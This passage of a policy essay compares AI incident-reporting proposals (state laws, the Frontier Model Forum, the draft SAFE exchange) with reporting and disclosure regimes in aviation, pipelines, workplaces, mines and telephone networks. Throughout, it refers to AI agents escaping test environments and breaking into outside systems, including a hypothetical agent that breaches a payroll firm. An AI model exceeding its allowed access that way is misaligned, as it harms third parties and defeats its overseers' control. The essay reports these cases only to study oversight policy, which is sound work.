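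The FAA's exceptions would also exclude much of what AI developers need to report. If officials treated stolen data as an accident, Alder would get no immunity for the payroll case, though it might for a failed login. The five-year condition suits a pilot who seldom breaks a rule, but a company that runs millions of tests would soon use up its one grant of immunity. OpenAI had published 19 incidents by October 2026.

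Finding a recipient that does not regulate AI developers is easier. The standards agency NIST, one of three federal agencies that accept voluntary reports, cannot fine developers and could take the role NASA has in aviation reporting. The states have chosen differently. Illinois, for example, sends each report directly to the attorney general, who enforces the law.

Confidential reporting is only one part of aviation safety. Federal investigators also publish their findings on serious accidents, and one such investigation revealed United's near miss. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents and near misses. Neither the EU nor the American states require them. Copying only the confidential system would leave the public dependent on what companies choose to say.

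Pilots also know that others may have seen their mistakes. Controllers watch planes on radar, and several groups may report the same event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

No such outside observers see Alder's logs. The payroll firm might notice a break-in, but it could not easily tell whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face had the same problem at first. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on which records companies must keep. Both would make discovery more likely, which would give a company a reason to report even if nobody can offer it immunity.

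### The AI industry's own exchanges

AI companies have one confidential exchange in operation and a second under discussion. Neither combines a public body that receives reports, immunity and an open database, as the reporting system for pilots does.

| | Aviation system | Rail system | Frontier Model Forum | Shared AI Findings Exchange (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone | Workers at participating railroads | Six AI companies | Member organizations |
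| Who receives reports | NASA | NASA | Other members | The exchange |
| Protection | Limited immunity from FAA penalties | Limited immunity from discipline and federal penalties | Limits on how members use the information | No formal safe harbor |
| What the public can read | De-identified accounts, newsletter | De-identified accounts, since 2021 | No individual reports | Members' own factual reports, "when appropriate"; general safety advice |

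The Frontier Model Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect members' trade secrets and keep the exchange within competition law. Members may use what they learn for safety purposes such as testing models, strengthening safeguards and monitoring for misuse. The Forum hopes to admit more companies, share some information with governments and distribute safety tools more widely. Alder could tell the other members how well its agent guessed passwords, but an open connection in a test network does not clearly fit any of the three kinds of information the agreement covers.

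The exchange had been running for more than a year when OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic, Google and Meta, all members, disclosed similar break-ins only afterwards. OpenAI may have had little to share earlier, since its leaders had not understood what its agents were doing. Still, if Matias and Zhang are right that the public news prompted other developers to search for break-ins, the private exchange had not already led them to do so.

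The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would directly cover cases like Alder's. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented a draft in August and cited NASA's system as an example. Nvidia, Hugging Face, Cisco and several other companies helped write the draft for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations.

Under the draft, Alder would notify the payroll firm as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. It would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, when appropriate, and an update on its repairs within 90. Believing that the payroll firm was part of a simulation would not excuse Alder from reporting, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would also report certain near misses and preserve their agents' logs.

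SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies. It could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings that any developer could use. Because Alder would publish its own account, readers would presumably know whose agent was involved. That would make SAFE more open about companies than NASA's system. But Cybersecurity Dive notes that publication would be subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", which could make it easy for a reluctant company to delay.

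Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared an agent's logs to an aircraft's flight recorder and said that SAFE follows NASA's system. Flight recorders and NASA's system are separate parts of aviation safety. Accident investigators rely on flight recorders, while NASA collects people's accounts and does not verify them. To use logs as Boitano suggests, SAFE would need experts with access to them and some assurance that the company had handed over everything relevant.

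Accascina's main criticism of SAFE is that no public body would hold the reports. Aviation reports go to NASA, which is neither a regulator nor a company, but SAFE would be run by its participating organizations, and governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina wants public institutions to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, without access to the confidential reports. The company responsible could point out errors and specific dangers in a planned publication, but should not be the only judge of whether publishing is safe. Otherwise developers outside the exchange would keep repeating mistakes that its members already understood.

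Commenting on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores argued that pilots file reports partly because they get immunity, and that lawmakers would struggle to justify offering AI companies the same after a summer of escapes. Flores also argued that an oversight body that depends on volunteered evidence has no way of its own to detect incidents. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists.

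SAFE's supporters answer the worry about control by promising independent governance that no single company or part of the industry dominates. Techzine reported that Nvidia stepped back in September and the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation as a neutral host. Supporters expect companies to take part even without immunity, because cybersecurity firms already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share.

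Neutral management would stop one company from steering SAFE's findings, but it would not give anyone outside the industry a right to see the evidence behind them. The enthusiasm Soriano described may also come mostly from companies with fewer problems to report. In August, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance. The railroads' 2023 pledge shows that even companies that publicly promise to join may do little to follow through.

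## Deterrence: what published safety records change, from pipelines to mines

Confidential systems such as NASA's can spread a warning, but they put no public pressure on the company whose failure prompted it. Supporters of publishing company names expect public pressure to make companies more careful, and studies of American workplaces and mines suggest it can. The evidence from pipelines is much weaker, even though the US regulator publishes incidents under the operators' names. Heart surgeons in New York seem to have protected their published records partly by turning away the sickest patients.

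### How publicity could make a company more careful

Suppose Alder could pay a second engineer to check the network before each test. The engineer would cost 2, in the units of the earlier example, and would cut the yearly chance of a break-in from 0.2 to 0.1. Hiring the engineer saves Alder money if

*cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of an incident × loss from an incident*

The loss depends on what happens to Alder's report, and on whether Alder files one.

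| Situation | Alder's loss from a break-in | Average saving from the engineer | Worth a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | 10 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | No |
| Named report | 30 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | Yes |
| Naming rule, but Alder stays silent (chance of discovery 0.3) | 18 | 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 | No |
| Naming rule with a fine of 50 for silence, so Alder reports | 30 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | Yes |

A naming rule therefore deters Alder only if Alder expects its failures to become public. If Alder can usually hide a break-in, it avoids most of the publicity and has less reason to prevent the next one.

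The difference between 10 and 30 is the damage to Alder's reputation, which occurs only if people change how they treat Alder.

| Who might respond | What they might do | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy from someone else | A competitor with a better record, and a contract they can leave |
| Investors | Sell their shares or demand changes | Shares they can sell, and an incident serious enough to affect profits |
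| Insurers | Charge more or refuse cover | Policies that cover such incidents, and enough data to compare companies |
| Local residents | Oppose a new site | A project nearby that needs official approval |
| People harmed | Sue | Proof of who harmed them, and a legal claim that fits |
| Regulators and legislators | Inspect, fine or pass stricter laws | Legal powers and staff |
| Rival firms | Check their own systems, or advertise a better record | Enough detail to compare the incident with their own operations |
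| Employees | Complain, bargain or leave | A union or other job offers |

Some of these people can act even if the report isn't published. A regulator learns Alder's name from a confidential report, and the payroll firm could learn whom to sue from a private notice. Customers, investors and residents usually depend on public information.

### What American pipeline operators report

The United States has about 3 million miles of pipelines for natural gas, oil and other hazardous liquids, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOT's Federal Pipeline Safety Program* (2019). The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) regulates their safety, and state agencies do most of the inspections. Operators must call a national emergency center within an hour of confirming a serious incident and send PHMSA a written report within 30 days.

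Stafford (2013), in *Will Additional Federal Enforcement Improve the Performance of Pipelines in the U.S.?*, listed the events that counted as incidents at the time:

- a death, or an injury that puts someone in the hospital;
- an explosion or an unintended fire;
- property damage of at least $50,000, not counting the lost gas or oil;
- an unintended loss of at least five gallons of hazardous liquid or three million cubic feet of gas;
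- an emergency that shuts down a facility;
- anything else the operator considers significant.

In 2021, PHMSA raised the damage threshold for gas pipelines to $122,000 and tied it to inflation. A gas leak that caused $100,000 of damage and met none of the other tests would have counted as an incident in 2020 but not in 2022.

These thresholds are far lower than those in the state AI laws, and PHMSA publishes much more than any AI authority plans to. Anyone can download its incident files, which give the operator's name, the place, the cause and the damage. Its *Enforcement Activity* page also has records of its cases against each operator. However, GAO found in November 2022 that PHMSA's enforcement website fully met only two of five key practices for presenting government data openly. PHMSA officials said they wanted to improve it but had to fix their electronic records first. A resident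 can compare two operators, but has to know that the data exist and how to read them.

Pipeline operators also have less opportunity than AI developers to hide failures. Stafford notes that outsiders made up almost three-quarters of the people killed or injured in pipeline incidents between 2008 and 2012. An operator that failed to report an incident risked a fine of up to $1 million, and anyone who deliberately broke the rules risked up to five years in prison. In Alder's terms, the chance of discovery and the penalty for it are both high. Naming operators therefore probably suppresses few reports of serious incidents, though small leaks in remote places are easier to leave unreported.

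### Pipeline safety and federal enforcement

Whether American pipelines are getting safer depends on the period. Stafford wrote in 2013 that the safety record of long-distance fuel pipelines had improved significantly. Pipeline Safety Trust (2023), an advocacy group, told Congress that the country had made no real progress since 2010. It said that in a little over two years, operators had reported 1,300 failures, which killed or hospitalized 74 people and did nearly $1 billion of damage. Yearly deaths are a poor guide because one explosion can account for a large share of them. They ranged from 7 in 2001 to 53 in 1996, and an explosion in San Bruno, California, caused 8 of the 22 deaths in 2010.

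Stafford tested whether federal enforcement made operators more careful. The study covered the 344 operators with at least 100 miles of pipeline, which had more than 90% of the incidents between 2006 and 2011. It compared each operator's safety record in 2009 and 2010 with how often the federal government had inspected it, fined it or opened cases against it in 2006–2008. It adjusted for the operator's earlier record, size, region and type of pipeline, and for state enforcement.

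More inspections were not associated with fewer incidents. Each additional $1 million in proposed fines was associated with about 1.3 more incidents over the following two years. Fines are unlikely to cause leaks. More likely, the government fines the operators with the worst problems, and the adjustments did not fully account for this. Stafford also checked whether operators that escaped federal enforcement might have reported less, and concluded that this could not explain why more inspections were not associated with fewer incidents.

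Opening a formal case looked more effective. Each additional case was associated with about 390 fewer barrels spilled, $2 million less property damage and 0.18 fewer injuries per operator, but also with slightly more incidents. A later study by Stafford found that state fines significantly reduced incidents on natural gas pipelines.

Neither study measured publicity. PHMSA publishes its cases by operator, so bad press might explain part of their effect, but so might the orders that cases can end in, such as an order to replace a section of pipe. Nobody appears to have separated the effect of publicity from that of the orders. This would be hard because federal rules publicize every operator's cases in the same way, which leaves no unnamed group for comparison.

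Even an attentive customer or insurer would struggle to learn much from one year of these records. In 2010, 69% of the operators in Stafford's study reported no incidents, and many of them may have been lucky. Several years of records are more useful, because operators with more incidents in 2006–2008 also tended to have more in the next two years.

### Europe's shared database

In 1982, six European gas companies began pooling their records of leaks from high-pressure pipelines. Their organization, the European Gas Pipeline Incident Data Group (EGIG), now has more than a dozen members and data going back to 1970. It counts every unintended gas release, however small, from members' onshore steel pipelines above a certain pressure, but leaves out leaks inside fenced installations such as compressor stations.

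EGIG's public reports list the member companies but do not attribute any leak to a particular one. They break down the leak totals by cause and by the pipe's diameter, age, wall thickness and depth. An engineer can learn from them, without knowing who owned the pipes, that excavators puncture thin, shallow pipes more often than thick, deep ones.

European companies' pipeline leak rate fell from nearly 0.9 leaks per 1,000 kilometers a year in the early 1970s to less than 0.2 in the 2010s, while their shared database named no companies. Long-distance pipelines in the United States, where the regulator names operators, also became safer over the decades, if Stafford is right.

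Naming may still have reduced American leaks. Better steel and coatings, devices that inspect a pipe from the inside, and services that tell excavators where pipes lie would have reduced leaks on both continents. To isolate the effect of naming, an analyst would need to know how far American rates would have fallen without it. The two sets of figures also aren't directly comparable, because EGIG counts tiny gas leaks that fall below the American thresholds, while PHMSA also counts oil spills and leaks from the local pipes that supply homes.

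European operators also faced some publicity. They answer to national regulators, and a large explosion puts the owner's name in the newspapers regardless of what EGIG publishes. The database shows that companies will share detailed records with one another when the public sees only totals, but it doesn't show that publishing the totals made anyone more careful.

### A confidential system for American pipelines

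Congress may add a confidential system to the public one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9338* (2026) would have PHMSA set up a voluntary exchange for safety data and lessons. An outside data manager would receive the information and remove identifying details, and teams of experts would analyze it. The government could not use the exchange to enforce pipeline safety rules.

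A board of 15 would run it, with five members each from government, the industry and public groups such as safety campaigners and labor unions. Decisions would need two-thirds of the board plus one, or 11 votes, so neither the industry nor the government could decide anything alone. The board would report publicly at least once a year on the issues under study and the trends found. The public would have a larger role than in the AI industry's proposed SAFE exchange, where governments could only observe.

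The bill also bars the exchange from accepting information about an operator without that operator's permission. A welder who notices a dangerous practice could not report it the way a pilot reports to NASA, and an operator could keep out its most embarrassing problems. The exchange would probably collect useful inspection data from companies that already want to share it, but it would be less effective at uncovering problems that a company prefers to hide.

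The Senate's bill would similarly offer companies confidentiality in exchange for what they volunteer. Both bills would also raise the maximum fine for a single violation of pipeline safety rules, which was $272,926 at the end of 2024. The Senate's bill would raise it to $400,000, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Section-by-Section Analysis of the PIPELINE Safety Act of 2025* (2026), and the House's to $341,200.

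The Senate passed its bill unanimously on April 29, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Pipeline Safety Programs Reauthorization Passed by Senate*, 2026). The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its version 41 to 8 on July 21 (Picon, *Bipartisan pipeline safety bill clears House panel*, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

Safety campaigners have supported confidential sharing as an addition to public records. In testimony some years earlier, Weimer listed the exchange among several "hopeful initiatives". Another advocate, Caram, has asked Congress to make operators disclose more safety information to the public and to improve the data they report.

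### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best evidence that naming companies deters violations comes from an arbitrary cutoff used by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. In 2009, OSHA began sending local newspapers a press release whenever it proposed large fines against an employer. Johnson (2022) gives the cutoff as $40,000. A factory facing a fine of $41,000 is probably much like one facing $39,000, but OSHA would normally publicize only the first.

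Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used that cutoff to compare later outcomes at other workplaces. Where OSHA had issued a press release, other employers broke fewer safety rules and their workers suffered fewer injuries. Compliance at nearby workplaces improved by 73%, according to Talking Biz News. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release.

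Johnson found signs that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from workers, who might bargain harder or leave if they learned that a workplace was dangerous. The effect depends on workers hearing the news and having the power to respond. According to an American Economic Association article, weaker unions and the decline of local newspapers might reduce it today, although workers can spread such stories on social media.

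A press release might change which workplaces OSHA inspects, and this could bias the violation counts because OSHA records violations only where it inspects. Johnson examines this problem in an appendix. The fall in injuries makes it less worrying, since employers record injuries whether or not an inspector visits, though an employer that fears publicity might also record fewer of them.

The study is strong evidence that publicity can deter, but OSHA issued its press releases after an inspector had already found violations, so an employer could not avoid one by keeping quiet. If Alder is named only when it reports itself, it can respond to the threat of publicity by securing its tests or by reporting less. Employers facing OSHA could only make their workplaces safer or contest the fine. An AI authority that named companies after its own inspections would be closer to what Johnson studied.

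### Mine safety records in financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mining companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to disclose their safety records in those reports. According to *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, these records include safety violations, official orders, penalties and deaths.

The same records were already public elsewhere, so researchers could measure the effect of requiring companies to report them to investors. They compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't, before and after the rule. The study covered 151 SEC-registered mine owners, according to Woody in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. At their mines, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Productivity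 also fell, which is consistent with miners working more slowly and carefully.

The fall in citations is the more convincing result because federal inspectors write the citations, whereas mine operators report injuries themselves and could have begun to leave some out. The citations are also counted per hour of inspection, so the fall does not simply reflect fewer inspections.

*Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, found that when a company disclosed that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines, its market value fell by 0.39% on average, or $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion. Investors may have been reacting partly to lost production, since inspectors can order miners out of the dangerous area. But changes in mutual funds' holdings suggested that the disclosures had also made investors more aware of safety.

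Mine owners had been named online for years, yet putting the same facts in a document that investors read still changed their behavior. This suggests that PHMSA's website may have less effect on pipeline companies than its openness implies. An AI authority that posts incidents in an obscure register might make companies uncomfortable by naming them but do little to deter incidents.

Mine operators also take more care after a disaster, with or without a new disclosure rule. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80%. Productivity fell by 11%, a loss worth about 2.5 times the gain in safety by the study's estimate. Companies can evidently overreact to bad news, so more care is not always worth the lost productivity.

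### Reporting data breaches to state officials

American data breach laws differ from state to state, which allows a rare comparison between telling the people affected and telling the authorities. Only 20 states set a deadline in days for telling consumers, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026), and some also require a report to the attorney general.

Kesari (2024) used those differences to test which provisions reduce identity theft. The method, synthetic control, combines data from several states without a rule into an imitation of the state that adopted it. If the real state and its imitation had similar rates of identity theft before the rule and different rates afterwards, the rule is a likely cause. Kesari measured identity theft by consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission since 2000, so companies could not improve the results by hiding breaches.

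Requiring companies to notify consumers had only a small effect. The 10% fall in complaints mentioned earlier came from laws that also required notifying state officials, whose investigations companies may fear.

That finding weakens the assumption that deterrence requires publicity. Some attorneys general post breach notices online with the company's name, but the study does not separate those states from states that don't publish the notices, so it can't show how much naming adds to deterrence. It suggests, though, that a report can deter when its recipient has the power to punish, which gives some support to the confidential reports that will go to Illinois's attorney general.

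### Heart surgeons and their sickest patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in 1990. The newspaper *Newsday* then won a lawsuit to obtain individual surgeons' figures. The state adjusted each death rate for the patients' age and illnesses, to be fair to surgeons who took on difficult cases. The statewide adjusted rate fell 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

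The adjustment can't capture everything a surgeon sees. Suppose the state's formula puts a patient's risk of dying at 5%, but the surgeon sees that the patient is unusually frail and thinks the risk is 15%. Operating would probably worsen the surgeon's published record, even if surgery were the patient's best chance. Refusing would not, because the record leaves out patients who die without an operation.

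Pennsylvania published similar figures. In a survey there, 59% of heart specialists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for their most severely ill patients, and 63% of surgeons said they were less willing to operate on such patients. These are opinions, and doctors who disliked the publications had a reason to exaggerate.

The economists Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite tested the claim in 2003 by using Medicare records to compare elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states, before and after publication began. Surgeons in the two states shifted toward healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse health and higher costs. Other researchers had found that death rates after bypass surgery fell faster among New York's Medicare patients than nationwide. Both findings can be true because death rates after surgery cover only patients whom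 surgeons accepted, while the economists also followed patients who never had an operation.

Patients made little use of the figures. A later study found that hospitals and surgeons with good results did not gain a larger share of the state's patients. But the surgeons with the worst results were much more likely than others to stop operating. Publication seems to have worked mainly on doctors and hospitals, who knew colleagues would read the figures.

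For AI developers, the equivalent of a very sick patient is a dangerous test, such as Alder's hacking test. If the public judges developers by how many incident reports name them, Alder could improve its record by dropping that test and releasing the model without knowing what it can do. It could also pay an outside laboratory to run the test and hope that readers blame the laboratory. Publishing the number of dangerous tests each company runs would help, but readers would still need to know how dangerous those tests were.

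### Who could put pressure on frontier developers

Investors are among the most likely to respond. The parent companies of Google and Meta are already publicly traded, and Anthropic has filed to go public. A company about to sell shares has much to lose from a bad headline, and even more if buyers later discover that it hid an incident. If investors reacted to the payroll case as they did to dangerous mines, a developer worth $100 billion would lose $390 million in market value, compared with California's maximum fine of $1 million. They might well react less strongly, because a dangerous mine may have to stop work, while Alder can go on selling its model. For a company as large as Google, one escaped agent may hardly affect profits.

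American securities rules don't guarantee that investors will hear about such incidents. In 2023, the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to promptly disclose serious cybersecurity incidents. The rule concerns harm to a company's own systems and data, so a break-in by Alder's agent at another company would not clearly qualify. A rule modeled on the one for mines would require disclosure of such break-ins, though only by companies that file with the SEC.

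Business customers have the skill to understand an incident report and are large enough to demand changes. A bank that pays Alder millions a year can ask for proof that Alder has isolated its test networks. Threatening to leave is harder, because only a few companies offer models of the same quality. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all disclosed break-ins within a few months of one another, so a customer who wanted to avoid developers with incidents would have had few alternatives. Named reports would be more useful to these customers if they showed how each company had responded, since the responses differed more than the incidents did.

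The pressure from employees that Johnson found probably exists at AI developers in a different form. They compete for a small number of researchers, who can easily find other work and often care about safety. But most of Alder's staff can already learn about a failed test without a public report, and they had less personal reason to react than factory workers did, because the break-in put the payroll firm's clients at risk, not them.

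Insurers could base a company's premiums on its safety record, as they do for drivers. They would need policies that clearly cover damage by AI agents, and they would need data on many comparable incidents to estimate the risk. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers and their models change rapidly, insurers may learn little about next year's incidents from last year's. Detailed accounts of causes and repairs would probably help them more than a count of incidents.

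Local opposition matters for pipelines because an explosion can kill people who live nearby and a new line needs permits. An AI agent, by contrast, can do damage on another continent. Residents can still oppose a developer's data center, but noise and electricity prices give them more immediate reasons to do so than an agent's break-in at a distant payroll firm.

People harmed by an agent have the clearest need for the company's name, because they can't sue a developer they can't identify. But the name doesn't have to be public for them to learn it. A duty to notify victims would be enough to tell the payroll firm, and sooner than a yearly report would. It's less certain that the firm could win a lawsuit, because American hacking law requires proof of intent and a negligence claim against Alder would depend on state law.

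Regulators can use a confidential report to put pressure on a company, as the EU's AI Office did with OpenAI. Publicity adds pressure from legislators and from officials elsewhere who did not receive the report. In the American states, though, an authority has little to enforce once a company has reported on time.

Rival developers may be the most important audience for a named report. OSHA's press releases changed the behavior of employers they didn't name, presumably because those employers could imagine being next. There are so few frontier developers that a single named report could reach all of them within a day, and each would know that it ran similar tests. But they would have reason to fear being next only if an authority could find their incidents without their help. Authorities mostly can't do that at present, so a developer that reads about Alder's incident may check its own network,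 or may say less about what it finds there.

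## Learning: what changed when telephone outage reports were closed to the public

From 1992 to 2004, American telephone companies had to report large failures to their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and anyone could read the reports, which named the companies. In August 2004, the FCC closed the reports to the public but still required companies to file them. The same industry has therefore worked under both public and confidential reporting. Outside researchers lost access to records they had found useful, and state officials did not get direct access until 2022. It is much less clear whether telephone service became less reliable as a result.

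### What a final report contained

In June 1991, two failures at opposite ends of the country cut off local telephone service to 8 million people. A few months later, AT&T lost most of its long-distance service in New York City for more than seven hours. Air traffic control relied on the same lines, and the failure canceled or delayed 1,174 flights.

GAO's *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993) found that people sensed telephone outages were becoming more common, but nobody, including the FCC, knew how often they happened. GAO had to survey 18 companies to find out. They listed 1,006 outages in 1990 and 1991 that each affected at least 10,000 customers for at least 15 minutes.

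From April 1992, telephone companies had to notify the FCC within 90 minutes of any outage that affected at least 50,000 customers for half an hour or more. The FCC later lowered the threshold to 30,000 customers. In the first six months, companies reported 54 outages above the original threshold, compared with 43 they had told GAO about in the same months of 1991. Publicity evidently didn't stop them from reporting, although outages may also have become more frequent.

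A final report was due within 30 days. It had to give the root cause, list any "best practices" that applied, and evaluate how well they had worked. The best practices were voluntary recommendations from the Network Reliability Council, a committee of industry leaders that the FCC had set up. One practice was to keep backup power and signaling links physically separate from the main ones, so that a single accident could not destroy both.

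Reports also distinguished the root cause of an outage from its direct cause, as Enriquez, Brown and Patterson explain in *Lessons from the PSTN for Dependable Computing*. The root cause might be a hidden software error, and the direct cause might be a technician's mistake during maintenance that set off the outage. A company that knew only about the technician's mistake might retrain its staff and leave the software error unfixed. California's form for AI incidents has no question about either cause.

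At first, people had to visit the FCC's offices in Washington to read the reports, but the FCC later put them online, according to *Why are FCC outage reports treated as confidential?* (Donelan, 2021), a message to a mailing list for network operators. From May 1993, however, a federal body called the National Communications System handled reports about nuclear power plants, major military bases and key government facilities, because some were sensitive. Donelan remembers that one report, about a circuit serving Area 51, a secret air base, disappeared after the company filed it.

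### How the reports led to recommendations

The Network Reliability Steering Committee, an industry group, looked for patterns in the reports. When it saw a worrying rise in one kind of failure, a team of experts studied the cases and proposed new practices. Later reports showed whether companies were following those practices and whether the practices worked. The FCC (1994) planned to check both.

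The committee also passed each company's report to the others almost immediately. The Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team (1996), an industry group that advised the FCC, called this "probably the most beneficial service" the committee provided. Other companies could learn from a report which equipment had failed and whether software was involved, then check their own networks before the same failure happened to them.

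The team also surveyed companies that did not have to report. Cellular companies investigated the causes of their own failures but generally did not share the results outside their corporate group, though a few told their suppliers. Landline companies shared information with one another. The FCC's rule was probably one reason, but they also had some long-standing sharing arrangements.

By 2004 there were more than 700 best practices. How many of them came from the mandatory reports became a point of dispute when the FCC proposed to make wireless and satellite companies report too. CTIA, the wireless industry's association, put the share at less than 5%. The FCC answered in its August 2004 order, *New Part 4 of the Commission's Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications*, that nobody had explained how they calculated this figure. It gave its own account of where the practices came from:

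| Source | New practices |
|---|---|
| The first council's study of industry failures, including outages reported to the FCC | 175 |
| A team that studied cable cuts | 29 |
| A team that studied mistakes in following procedures | 26 |
| A team that studied faults in the clocks that keep networks synchronized | 3 |

The three teams alone produced 58 practices. If all of them were still on the list of 777 in 2004, they made up 7.5% of it, more than CTIA's figure. Only 261 of the 777 practices concerned network reliability, the main subject of the reports, and the 58 would make up 22% of those. The FCC was defending its own program, but unlike CTIA, it showed its evidence. Cingular, a wireless company that opposed mandatory reporting, conceded that the FCC had made "a good case" that analyzing outages had led to best practices.

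However, these figures measure the value of requiring reports, not of publishing them. The steering committee could have done much of the same work with confidential copies. Public access mattered more to readers outside the committee. The FCC thought, for example, that businesses and universities with private telephone networks had also learned from the reports.

### A voluntary trial without names

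Between 1999 and 2003, the FCC encouraged the companies its rules didn't cover to try voluntary reporting. Participating companies helped design the process to keep their information confidential, and outside readers received "scrubbed" reports. In a later industry version, scrubbing meant removing anything that identified the company.

In the last phase of the trial, organizers asked 28 companies to report outages each month or confirm that they had none. An average of 17.5 did so each month. The number rose to 23 a month in the third quarter of 2003, then fell to about 19. Most reports left important fields blank, according to the FCC's February 2004 proposal, also titled *New Part 4 of the Commission's Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications*.

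A group of business customers, the eCommerce & Telecommunications User Group, reviewed the results and judged the trial a failure. For example, companies did not have to say whether an outage had affected wireless or satellite service, so readers could not tell how reliable either was. The FCC later wrote that it knew of no best practice that the wireless trials had created or changed.

Many companies did not take part in the trial or reported very little, even though it offered them confidentiality. In terms of Alder's earlier calculation, confidentiality gave companies less reason to avoid reporting, but they still lost nothing by not reporting. New York City and two local government associations told the FCC that voluntary reporting had a "free rider" problem. A company that files a good report pays for the work, while most of the benefit goes to others.

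The trial was voluntary as well as anonymous, and the customers complained about missing technical details, so it doesn't show that removing names made the reports useless. A compulsory report without a company's name could still have included which service failed and why.

Telephone companies nevertheless asked the FCC in 2004 to rely on a new voluntary system run by the industry. Several told the FCC that it was already receiving the system's reports. The FCC replied that it had received none, and that one of its employees had been asked to leave when trying to attend a meeting of the industry group. It also calculated that fewer than 1% of the country's 4,748 long-distance and local carriers were associated with the system. That percentage is a little misleading because a few large companies served most customers, but the industry could not show how many of those companies were filing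 complete reports.

### The decision of August 2004

In its February proposal, the FCC had written that companies and equipment makers learned directly from one another's failures, and that this learning would probably have been less successful if the reports had not been public. It asked for comments on whether security now required restricting access to the reports.

Six months later, the FCC extended compulsory reporting to wireless and satellite companies and made every report "presumptively" confidential. This means that the FCC refuses requests for reports by default, but must still consider each request on its facts.

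| | 1992 to August 2004 | After the 2004 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Landline telephone companies, including cable companies that offered telephone service | Also wireless, paging and satellite companies |
| Main threshold | 30 minutes and 30,000 customers (at first 50,000) | 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes |
| Final report | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Who can read it | Anyone | The FCC and the Department of Homeland Security; since 2022, other agencies that qualify |
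| What the FCC publishes | Individual reports with the company's name | Aggregated reports, and some investigations of major outages |

The FCC gave three reasons for closing the reports. One was the Department of Homeland Security's argument that, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, an enemy could use the reports to find weak points in the network. In 1992, the FCC had dismissed the fear of helping saboteurs as unsupported, but it now accepted the department's argument, which most of the companies shared.

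The second reason was competition. Telephone companies complained that rivals had used their outage reports in marketing campaigns. Under the case law the FCC relied on, an agency could withhold a company's information if competitors would use it to cause substantial harm, but generally not just because it would annoy customers or embarrass the company. The complaints about rivals' marketing therefore gave the FCC a legal ground for secrecy that bad publicity alone would not have provided.

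Donelan remembers marketing as the real reason the FCC closed the reports. In Donelan's account, one company advertised itself as more reliable because it had reported fewer outages, the others complained, and the FCC closed all the reports instead of stopping the advertisements. This is one person's recollection 17 years later. The FCC's order confirms that companies complained about marketing, but the FCC gave at least as much weight to terrorism.

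Finally, the FCC wrote that publication could make companies "less forthright" in their reports. It gave this candor argument one sentence and no evidence. It could have compared twelve years of named reports with the confidential ones from the voluntary trial, whose quality it called very poor. The comparison would have been rough, because the named reports were compulsory, but the poor quality of the confidential ones hardly suggests that confidentiality by itself makes companies frank.

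### The redacted reports that the FCC did not publish

The telephone company Sprint proposed as a compromise that the FCC could "scrub" critical network information from each report and publish the rest. USTA, an association of telephone companies, supported the idea. The Department of Homeland Security thought it might be possible to separate sensitive information from information that was safe to share, and offered to work on a method.

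The FCC described this proposal in its order but never directly explained why it rejected it. It promised to use the reports in its own analyses and to advise industry committees without revealing anything useful to attackers or competitors. It also did not discuss publishing a full report after the company had fixed the weakness.

The voluntary system removed the company's name and kept the technical account. Sprint's proposal would have removed sensitive technical details and apparently left the name.

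The department's list of what needed protection included the direct and root causes, the length of the outage, the equipment that failed, the repairs, and how well best practices had worked, but not the company's name. If the FCC had removed everything on the list from Sprint's version, the public could have learned which company had an outage and when, but almost nothing that would help another company avoid one.

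The security argument supports withholding the cause of an outage, and the competition argument supports withholding the company's name. The FCC accepted both arguments and closed the reports to the public entirely, so the telephone case can't show what would have happened if the FCC had published de-identified reports with their technical details intact.

### What outsiders had done with the open reports

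Kuhn (1997), a computer scientist at NIST, used the reports in *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* to study why such a complicated system failed so rarely. Kuhn sorted about 300 outages from April 1992 to March 1994 by cause and measured the damage from each by multiplying the number of customers affected by the length of the outage.

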